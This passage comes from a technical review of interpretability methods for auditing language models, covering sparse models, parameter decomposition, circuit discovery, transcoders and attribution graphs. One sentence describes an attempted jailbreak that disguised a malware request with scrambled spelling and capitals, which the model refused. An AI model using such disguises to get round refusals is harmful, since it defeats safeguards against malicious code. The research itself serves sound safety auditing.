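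Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to train an interpretable frontier model in this way. They hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and use them to learn which patterns to look for in larger dense models. This would help only if dense models use the same patterns, and there is little evidence so far that they do.

### Connecting a sparse model to an existing one

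Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the two side by side with "bridges", pairs of maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They placed a bridge before each attention block and each neuron block. The training rewards accurate translation. It also requires that a computation that starts in one model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other still produce roughly the dense model's predictions.

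They tested the bridges on one four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that seemed to record the type of quote. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, changed the sparse channel to its value for a single quote, and carried that change over the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

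The bridges therefore work to some extent. The two successful interventions show that the dense model responds to the translated direction, as it might to a steering vector found by simpler means, but not that it works out the type of quote by the same steps as the sparse model. The researchers call these results preliminary. Since a sparse counterpart of a whole frontier model would be too expensive, they suggest training one only on text related to an important behaviour such as deception or refusal. This might make training affordable, but someone would first have to choose the behaviour.

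### Are experts modules?

Mixture-of-experts models have built-in parts and already work at very large scale. They replace a neuron block with several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Experts would be useful modules for an auditor only if each had a recognisable job. But developers use experts mainly to save computation, and training does not require an expert's job to make sense to a person.

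The evidence that experts have such jobs is weak. In 2024, Mixtral's developers looked for specialisation in the open model, which has eight experts in each layer, and found no obvious division by topic. The router distributed scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts among the experts in very similar ways. Its choices depended more on the form of the text. For example, it tended to send the indentation in program code to the same experts.

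An expert is also not simple inside. Gao and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models as dense, because almost all their weights are nonzero. They think experts could be useful in combination with sparse weights, because a network that uses only some of its parameters on each token might be able to have more connections without returning to superposition, but they have not tested this. The boundaries between experts are real features of the architecture, but an auditor does not yet have good reason to expect a behaviour of interest to stay within one expert.

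### Splitting the weights of a finished network

Parameter decomposition leaves the trained network as it is and splits its weights into overlapping pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that knows the sky is blue. That knowledge might involve many neurons in several layers, so no single neuron or layer would be the right unit. The network's parameters form one long list of numbers, $\theta^*$, and the part of those numbers that stores the fact is another list of the same length. The method aims to write $\theta^*$ as a sum of such lists, called parameter components. The network would need the component for the sky's color to answer a question about the sky, but on most other inputs one could delete that component without any effect.

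Many sets of components add up to the same network, so the method has to say which set it wants. Braun and colleagues' version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components $P_c$ with three loss terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_c P_c\Big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f(x;\theta^*),\, f(x;\kappa(x))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

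The first loss is the mean squared error between the original weights and the sum of the components. For the second, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on input $x$, then adds up only the top $k$ to get a reduced network $\kappa(x)$. The loss is the difference $D$ between the outputs of this network and the original. The third penalises the singular values $\lambda$ of the matrices in the components in use, those with $s_c(x)=1$. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. With $p$ below 1, this penalty favours components that use few directions and few layers.

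Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks where they knew the right answer. One has to squeeze its inputs through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are inputs and then recover them:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

Only a few inputs are active at a time, so the network can store them in superposition. The correct decomposition has one component for each input, and APD found it with a small error. It also succeeded on a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, and on one that spreads each function over several layers. But every component is as large as the network, so decomposing a large model would take an enormous amount of memory. APD also worked only for a narrow range of settings, and the right value of one setting, $k$, is unknown in advance for a real network.

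Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these large components with much smaller pieces. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents,

$$W^l \approx \sum_c \vec{U}^l_c\,(\vec{V}^l_c)^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent detects one direction in its input, $\vec{V}$, and writes one direction to its output, $\vec{U}$. In the French example, one subcomponent might detect the direction for "this text is French" and write a direction that raises the probability of French words. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

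SPD also no longer needs $k$. A small auxiliary network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input, and the method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1. One with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon, layerwise}} + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g^l_c|^p$$

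The two reconstruction terms penalise changes in the network's output after this random shrinking, one for shrinking in all layers at once and the other for shrinking in one layer at a time. The last term pushes the importances towards zero. SPD solved all of APD's toy problems and two harder ones on which APD struggled.

The random amounts matter because deleting all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once is too weak a test. If two subcomponents push the output equally far in opposite directions, deleting both changes nothing, even though the network uses both. Deleting one without the other reveals this. The weaker test would even accept a lookup table, with one invented subcomponent for each training example that reproduces the right output without explaining how the network works. If unimportant subcomponents can be partly present in any combination, the invented ones interfere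 with one another and make the output wrong.

### How far has decomposition scaled?

The first full language model decomposed this way was a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about half the size of the smallest GPT-2. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposed all of its weight matrices except those that convert between tokens and vectors. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds two terms to the loss. One penalises the damage from especially harmful combinations of deletions, which the training searches for because random sampling rarely finds the worst ones. The other penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because some had turned out to combine two unrelated functions.

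The model ended up with about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one token. How well these reproduce the model depends on what happens to the rest:

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of original training that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
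| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts that VPD marks as important therefore perform like a much less trained version of the model. This loss is serious but not unusual. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for GPT-4 when an SAE with 16 million latents replaced a single layer, although comparing this measure across such different models is risky.

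VPD's subcomponents look promising. VPD produced 6,500 to 7,000 regularly active subcomponents whether the researchers allowed it half or four times the usual total. By contrast, transcoders, which use sparsely active latents to imitate what a layer computes, split their latents more and more finely as their dictionaries grew. VPD also reproduced the model better than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the methods on matching objectives.

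Like many language models, the network has an attention head that attends mostly to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to trace this behaviour to one pair of subcomponents whose weights span all the heads in the layer. Removing the interaction between the two destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been at least moderately strong. An auditor who studied only the most obvious head would therefore have missed part of the mechanism.

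Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. When an adversarial search for harmful deletions among the unimportant subcomponents ran for 20 steps, the output's divergence from the original was 0.83 (identical outputs would score 0). After 320 steps it was 40.2. They do not think complete robustness is necessary, or even desirable, but they do not know how much is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. They also have no principled measure of how simple a component is, and have not explained how subcomponents interact through the neurons' nonlinear functions.

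These subcomponents are also very small, which is a further problem for an audit. Something like a module would have to be a cluster of many of them. The researchers wrote a clustering method but did not tune it carefully and rarely used it. It groups subcomponents that are important at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different tokens.

In a post announcing the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". One commenter on the post thought that small transformers might have sparse explanations but doubted that transformers are very sparse in general. The approach depends on sparsity, since a network that used most of its mechanisms on every token would have no short list of important ones.

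*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on one weight matrix from each of several larger models. A language model was shown four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different one, and was asked to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 37% of the time with VPD's components from GPT-2, 20% with those from Gemma 2 2B and 22% with those from Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. The paper promotes a rival method, and a test on single matrices may not suit a technique designed for whole models. Still, the results don't support the claim that VPD is ready for larger models.

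Cao and colleagues' own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), scored 57% on the Qwen matrix. It learns one set of sparse latents that both reconstruct the residual stream, as in an SAE, and switch the weight components on and off. The components are trained to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, so the training signal does not have to pass back through all the later layers. When the team removed components tied to a chosen feature in Qwen, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components. For VPD the ratio was 0.9, no better than chance.

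ASPD achieves this by giving up much of what distinguished parameter decomposition. It does not require the components to add up to the original weights, or the network's output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded components is deleted. Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements, found mixed or harmful effects, and left them out. The resulting method is close to a transcoder, which they show is a special case of their framework. A version of the transcoder scored 60% on the same Qwen matrix, slightly above ASPD, although its edits there were less precise.

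By late 2026, the largest model with any part decomposed in this way was Qwen-3-8B, but only one of its matrices was decomposed. The largest model that Cao and colleagues decomposed throughout its layers was GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters. That decomposition covered 72 weight matrices and used 442,368 components. In GPT-2, ASPD recovered much of a known circuit that decides which of two names should complete a sentence, though some components were less specific than the known mechanism. Under the stricter requirements, the largest model decomposed is still the one with 67 million parameters.

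Nobody has shown that parameter decomposition can scale to a frontier model, though unlike weight-sparse training, it has no known resource requirement that rules this out. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest two smaller tasks that might come first. One is to decompose a model only for the data relevant to a particular question. The other is to decompose only the weight changes from fine-tuning, which would leave the base model out of the analysis.

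## How are circuits found automatically in a large language model?

No matter how researchers divide a network into parts, they have to find out which parts contribute to a given behaviour and how those parts influence one another. A person can do this by trial and error for a few hundred parts, but software has to do most of the searching when there are millions. The first programs searched among a transformer's built-in attention heads and neuron blocks, and later ones search among learned latents.

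### Testing one connection at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that most published circuit studies followed the same routine. Researchers chose a behaviour and prompts that elicit it, decided how finely to divide the network, and repeatedly patched activations, discarding the parts that didn't matter. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

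One of their test prompts is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. The algorithm also needs a corrupted prompt that lacks the behaviour, here one whose first year ends in 01, so that nearly any ending is possible. It treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and neuron blocks, and the edges are the routes between them through the residual stream. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each node it takes the incoming edges in turn, replaces what the edge carries with the activation from the corrupted prompt, and runs the model again. It deletes the edge for good if

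$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the current circuit, $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without the edge being tested, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities differ from the model's. An edge therefore stays in the circuit only if removing it makes the predictions noticeably worse.

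For the war prompts, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But its results depended heavily on the settings, the measure of performance and the choice of corrupted prompts. It also tended to miss components that work against a behaviour, such as heads that make the correct answer less likely. Agreement with a circuit found by hand is an imperfect test, because Conmy and colleagues expect that people include edges that do nothing and overlook some that matter.

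The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the algorithm runs the model again for every edge it tests. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters, has about 33 times as many heads and neuron blocks as GPT-2 Small, so it has roughly a thousand times as many edges, and each run takes far more computation.

### Estimating all the effects at once

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, before Han and colleagues used it to score single neurons in their study of reasoning domains. As with neurons, the estimated effect of an edge is the difference between its activations on the corrupted prompt and on the original, or clean, prompt, multiplied by the gradient of the performance measure. This is like estimating how far a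 road climbs over the next kilometre from its slope at the start. The method needs two forward passes to record the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradients for every edge at once. For a pair of prompts in GPT-2 Small, these three passes replace as many as 32,000. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effect and keeps the top ones.

On three tasks whose circuits people had already worked out, attribution patching recovered the known edges better than ACDC on two, while the best version of ACDC did better on the third. This is surprising because attribution patching's estimates were poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with the true effects of patching on one task, completing the documentation of a Python function. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For the edges with the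 worst errors, the effect rose steeply at first and then levelled off as the activation moved from its clean to its corrupted value, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

The estimate can also fail completely. The KL divergence between a model and an unaltered copy of itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient at that point is also zero and every edge appears irrelevant. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using a different measure for each task, such as the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. They recommend using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which did better on the Python task than attribution patching alone.

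According to Barez and colleagues, later variants have improved the gradient estimates or traced effects from one token position to another. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes as well as its initial value.

### A trial on a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) tested existing tools on Chinchilla, using multiple-choice questions, at a time when most circuit work used models the size of GPT-2 Small. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla picked the correct letter 26% of the time, hardly better than guessing, but reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The full model picked the correct letter 68% of the time. Matching a known answer to its letter therefore seems to be a separate skill, and the researchers studied only that skill,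 on six topics the model handled well.

The researchers found the last steps of the circuit without a separate run for each component. Because the residual stream is a sum, each of the scores for A, B, C and D is also a sum of contributions from all heads and neuron blocks, provided the final rescaling of the stream is held fixed. Of these 5,200 components, 45 supplied 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. The researchers then ran the model on one question while patching in these 45 components' activations from another question. This was enough to recover most of the model's accuracy on the second question's answer.

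The most informative of the 45 were what Lieberum and colleagues called "correct letter" heads. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Heads in earlier layers pass them information about which answer is right. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing vectors called queries and keys. Lieberum and colleagues could compress these vectors to three dimensions without harming the heads' performance, and they guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's position in a list, such as first or second.

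They tested the guess by changing the prompts. Removing the introductory sentence or altering the punctuation made no significant difference. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the model itself did the task badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently rely partly on list position and partly on the specific letters. Lieberum and colleagues thought this would matter for unusual inputs, such as answers labelled 1, 2, C and D, where their account could not predict what the model would do.

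Locating the important components worked well in a model with 70 billion parameters, but they were only partly explained, even though the task was chosen for its simplicity. Thirteen of the 45 components were whole neuron blocks, and the study did not look inside them.

### From heads to latents

Looking inside the neuron blocks requires smaller nodes. For example, a capable model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Both routes give the same output, and a circuit of whole neuron blocks might not distinguish them. A circuit of latents could distinguish them if one latent stood for Texas and another for saying "Austin".

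Sparse autoencoders provide such latents, but make it hard to trace how one affects another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE latent is usually a combination of many neurons. If the Texas latent comes before a neuron block and the Austin latent after it, the first influences the second through all of those neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A circuit that lists all these neurons is far too dense to read. Patching or gradients can summarise their joint effect, but only for one input, because other inputs activate other neurons. A researcher could learn that the Texas latent activates the Austin latent on this prompt without learning whether it would do so in a sentence about Texan cattle.

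A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the neuron block. It has the same form as an SAE, but an SAE learns to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder receives the neuron block's input $x$ and learns to reproduce the block's output. The training loss penalises both the error and the total activation of the latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

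where $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ is the output of the original block, $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z$ contains the activations of its latents. Besides its decoder vector, each latent has an encoder vector, the direction it reads. The direct contribution of latent $i$ to a latent $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

with $d_i$ the decoder vector of the first and $e_j$ the encoder vector of the second. Only $z_i(x)$ depends on the input. The other factor comes from the weights alone, so it is the same in every sentence.

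This convenience does not seem to make a transcoder's latents harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random latents from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and judged them without knowing which were which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, replacing a block with a transcoder also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as using an SAE with a similar number of active latents.

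### Building a replacement model

Anthropic's researchers extended this idea to whole models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of the neuron block in that layer and in every later one. The reconstructed output of the block in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

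where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. The reason for this design is that models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a chain of seven steps in which every latent stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to latents in the first layer. In the graph for one prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7.

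The researchers trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million latents, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, with up to 30 million. They estimate that a transcoder with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours to train on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Since a transcoder imitates one particular model, a developer must repeat this training for each new model unless the latents carry over.

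Substituting the transcoder for all the neuron blocks gives a replacement model that keeps the original attention heads. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the easiest cases aren't counted. Still, a model that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining it.

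Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model, record the transcoder's error at each layer and token, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, so that every head attends to the same tokens as in the original run, and freeze the factors by which the model rescales its activations. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. But this match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the added constants would produce it however bad the transcoder was.

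Freezing the attention patterns makes the graph possible, because the heads then only move information and transform it linearly. Since the latents have also replaced the nonlinear neuron blocks, each latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier latents.

### Drawing and pruning the graph

An attribution graph contains a node for every active latent at every token, along with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ has the weight

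$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers that the two latents read from. $J$ describes how a change at the source's token and layer $\ell$ reaches the target's token and layer through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The sum covers all the layers to which the source writes before the target reads.

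In an invented example for the Dallas prompt, if a Texas latent has an activation of 4 and everything after $a_s$ in the formula comes to 0.5, its edge to a "say Austin" latent has a weight of 2. If a latent for naming capitals adds 1.5, the Austin latent's total input is 3.5, and more than half of it comes from the Texas latent. If the model had memorised the answer, the main edges would run straight from Dallas to Austin, and the Texas latent would contribute little.

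Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The method takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. With these values in a matrix $A$, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If Dallas supplied half of the Texas latent's input, and Texas supplied 40% of the Austin latent's input, the path through Texas would add 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to Dallas's influence on Austin. The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of that influence, then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers usually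 merge latents with similar roles into supernodes before trying to read it.

### Do the graphs match the model?

A graph built this way is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model. For the Dallas prompt, they would suppress the Texas latents there and check whether "Austin" became less likely.

Ameisen and colleagues ran such tests on several prompts, including "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph for this prompt contained two main routes. In one, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to latents for sums ending in 5. In the other, latents for the approximate size of the two numbers led to an approximate sum. The two routes combined to give 95. When the researchers reversed the sign of the latents for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning,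 reversing the latents for "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91. The two routes therefore appear to be separate, but the explanation of how the model computes the last digit is incomplete.

They also tested the graphs more systematically by removing each latent in turn, over 20 prompts, and measuring how much the activations of later latents changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. In a stricter test, they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions score 1), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A claim that one latent affects another in a nearby layer is therefore more trustworthy than a claim about a long chain.

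Some of the successful interventions are also weaker evidence than they appear. The tests freeze the attention patterns, as the graph does, so a direct edge is nearly guaranteed to pass. Only the indirect effects further along a path test the hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues usually intervened over the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to push latents to negative values because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They suspect that the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

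The transcoder's errors support that suspicion. The largest version trained on Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7% with an average of 235 active latents per token, compared with 11.5% and 88 for the 18-layer model. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so a path traced back to one stops there. In the graph for one ordinary prompt, about 39% of the influence on the output originated in error nodes rather than in the prompt's tokens. In an attempted jailbreak, which disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Safety auditors would most want to understand inputs like this one, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on unusual inputs.

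### What the graphs leave out

Freezing the attention patterns leaves another gap, because a graph then records what information a head moved from one token to another but not why the head attended there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to latents that respond to text following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model knew that B was correct. Lieberum and colleagues had studied this step in Chinchilla with older tools, and had at least found the heads responsible. Ameisen and colleagues chose their case studies to avoid behaviours that depend mainly on attention, and report many other cases in which this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless". Their successes are therefore weak evidence of how often the method would work on unselected prompts.

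The graphs also omit inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can affect the output. The same research programme found that latents for familiar people and topics suppress "can't answer" latents in Haiku. When the model invents an answer, it does so partly because the "can't answer" latents are off. The researchers found these latents by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about the fictitious Michael Batkin, a method that requires suspecting beforehand what might be missing.

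Finally, each graph covers a single prompt. The weights between latents are the same for every prompt, so they should allow more general conclusions, which was one of the original reasons for using transcoders. In practice, the weights are hard to interpret. Because millions of latents share one residual stream, many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often its two latents are active at the same time removes many of these misleading connections, but it can also discard important ones through which one latent keeps another inactive. General conclusions were easiest for addition, where the researchers could check every pair of numbers up to 99. Elsewhere, individual latents were often too narrow to cover even a simple task across prompts. For example, no latent was active on all of a set of twelve prompts that Haiku completes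 with "during".

Some work from 2026 addresses the problem of attention. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Draye and colleagues that fine-tunes a language model so that each head attends to only a few tokens, with little loss in performance. Attribution graphs of the fine-tuned model have fewer heads between one latent and the next, which makes the graphs easier to analyse. The method does not itself explain why a head attends where it does, and an auditor would be studying a modified model whose mechanisms may differ from the original's.

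Wu and Barez (2026) took another route and adapted a refined form of attribution patching to single prompts, including complex questions from users. Because the search takes place in the original model, there is no transcoder whose errors or different mechanisms could mislead. They also changed how to score the result. The usual measure of faithfulness patches the circuit's activations from a prompt $x_2$, which shows the behaviour, into a run on a prompt $x_1$, which does not:

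$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M(x_1 \text{ with the circuit patched}) - M(x_1)}{M(x_2) - M(x_1)}$$

where $M$ measures the behaviour. A value of 1 means that the circuit carries the whole difference between the prompts. If the two prompts score almost the same, however, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take extreme values, so Wu and Barez use a version that stays between 0 and 1. The drawback of searching the original model is that the nodes are again mostly heads and neuron blocks, which are difficult to interpret.

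## How can a graph of thousands of features be reduced to a few parts?

Even after pruning, an attribution graph is usually too large to read as an explanation. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports 1,182 latents left to interpret for the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Researchers can merge the latents into supernodes and then group the supernodes, for example into the stages of an algorithm. Each level of this hierarchy has fewer and larger parts than the one below, and a reader who doubts a part can look at the smaller parts inside it.

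### Grouping the Dallas graph

Birardi and Paulo's software put 458 of the 1,182 latents into eight supernodes: Dallas, state, capital, Texas, Austin, "say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin". The latents in a "say" group are active just before a word and make that word more likely, while those in the Texas group respond to Texas itself. The supernodes fit into three stages. Dallas, state and capital represent the question, Texas and "say Texas" represent the missing state, and the other three produce the answer. A researcher can now test whether the model identifies Texas first or has memorised a link from Dallas to Austin by checking whether the middle stage affects the answer.

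People who group latents by hand follow no single rule. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it continued with "DAG". Three latents on the word "Digital" responded to different spellings and contexts of the word, but only its first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers merged them. Elsewhere they grouped latents by the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote, or their connections in the graph. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote each other and to push later latents in the same direction. They also tried clustering by decoder vectors and by the graph's edges, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. Fully annotating one graph can take one or two hours, according to earlier work cited in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

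Reducing a graph to supernodes leaves a lot out. In the Dallas graph, 724 latents belong to no supernode, and Birardi and Paulo estimate that 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through the grouped latents. The figure is 30% for a published manual annotation of the same graph, which groups 21 latents into five supernodes. The higher score isn't evidence that the automatic grouping is more accurate, because the score rises with the number of latents included, whether or not they belong together. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of a model's behaviour their supernode diagrams explain, and they deliberately left out necessary but "boring" parts, such as latents that recognise a maths problem.

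Grouping also hides differences between the members. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, a supernode for Michael Jordan includes a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. They kept it because only its response to Jordan mattered for the prompt. Labels can also be wrong. Even when studying addition, the researchers at first labeled a latent "sums ending in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". That mistake would put the latent in the wrong stage, because it treats a latent for the numbers in the question as one for the answer.

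### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues automated the grouping with a language model, GPT-5 mini. The model writes a short description of each latent, based on five texts that strongly activate it and a list of the tokens it promotes. It then proposes supernodes based on the descriptions of the 50 most influential latents, the prompt, and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. It assigns the remaining latents in batches, then merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 latents.

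The researchers tried this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable latents that the pipeline failed to group, and in the third it contained none. A language model that knows where Dallas is might find a Texas group for that reason, although its instructions said to take names only from the latents' descriptions. The interventions in Gemma help address this concern, because suppressing the intermediate group made the correct answer less likely and doubling its activation made that answer more likely.

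Cheap annotation also lets researchers look for interesting graphs without choosing a behaviour first. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate them for signs of hidden steps, competing answers or unexpected mechanisms. They reviewed the ten highest-rated graphs by hand and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma continued a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Groups of latents for rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The other graph had separate supernodes for several Academy Award categories, which were competing candidates for the next word. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs by hand, so it is unknown how many interesting ones the rating missed.

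The method failed on arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues found two routes for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the last digit of the sum and one for its approximate size, and these would be natural supernodes. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems and got 1,885 groups, but only 12 of the group names described a step in the calculation. Most referred to a digit in the question, or to something as general as a number in the output. Gemma may add differently from Haiku, but it must process the digits somehow, and the groups describe little of that process.

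These uninformative groups still scored well on the standard automatic test. A language model was given a supernode's description and ten latents, one of them a member, and it picked the member 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On 15 graphs that people had also annotated, the automatic groups scored about 81%, compared with 67% for human groups of similar size. The arithmetic result makes it doubtful that the automatic groups were better explanations. The test measures whether a group's members resemble one another, and the members of "numbers" do. Patel and colleagues also point out that their method ignores each latent's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections to other latents. These may be what distinguishes one stage of arithmetic from the next.

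### Grouping by behaviour

A latent's responses to other prompts can show what it does on the prompt of interest. In Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting method, a language model writes four or five sentences that resemble the original prompt but vary its content, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Software records where each latent is most active in each sentence, then uses fixed rules to name or group the latents. If a latent's strongest activation is always on the same meaningful word, it gets that word's name. If the strongest activation is on words such as "is" or "the", and the latent is not in an early layer, the latent joins a "say" group for a nearby meaningful word.

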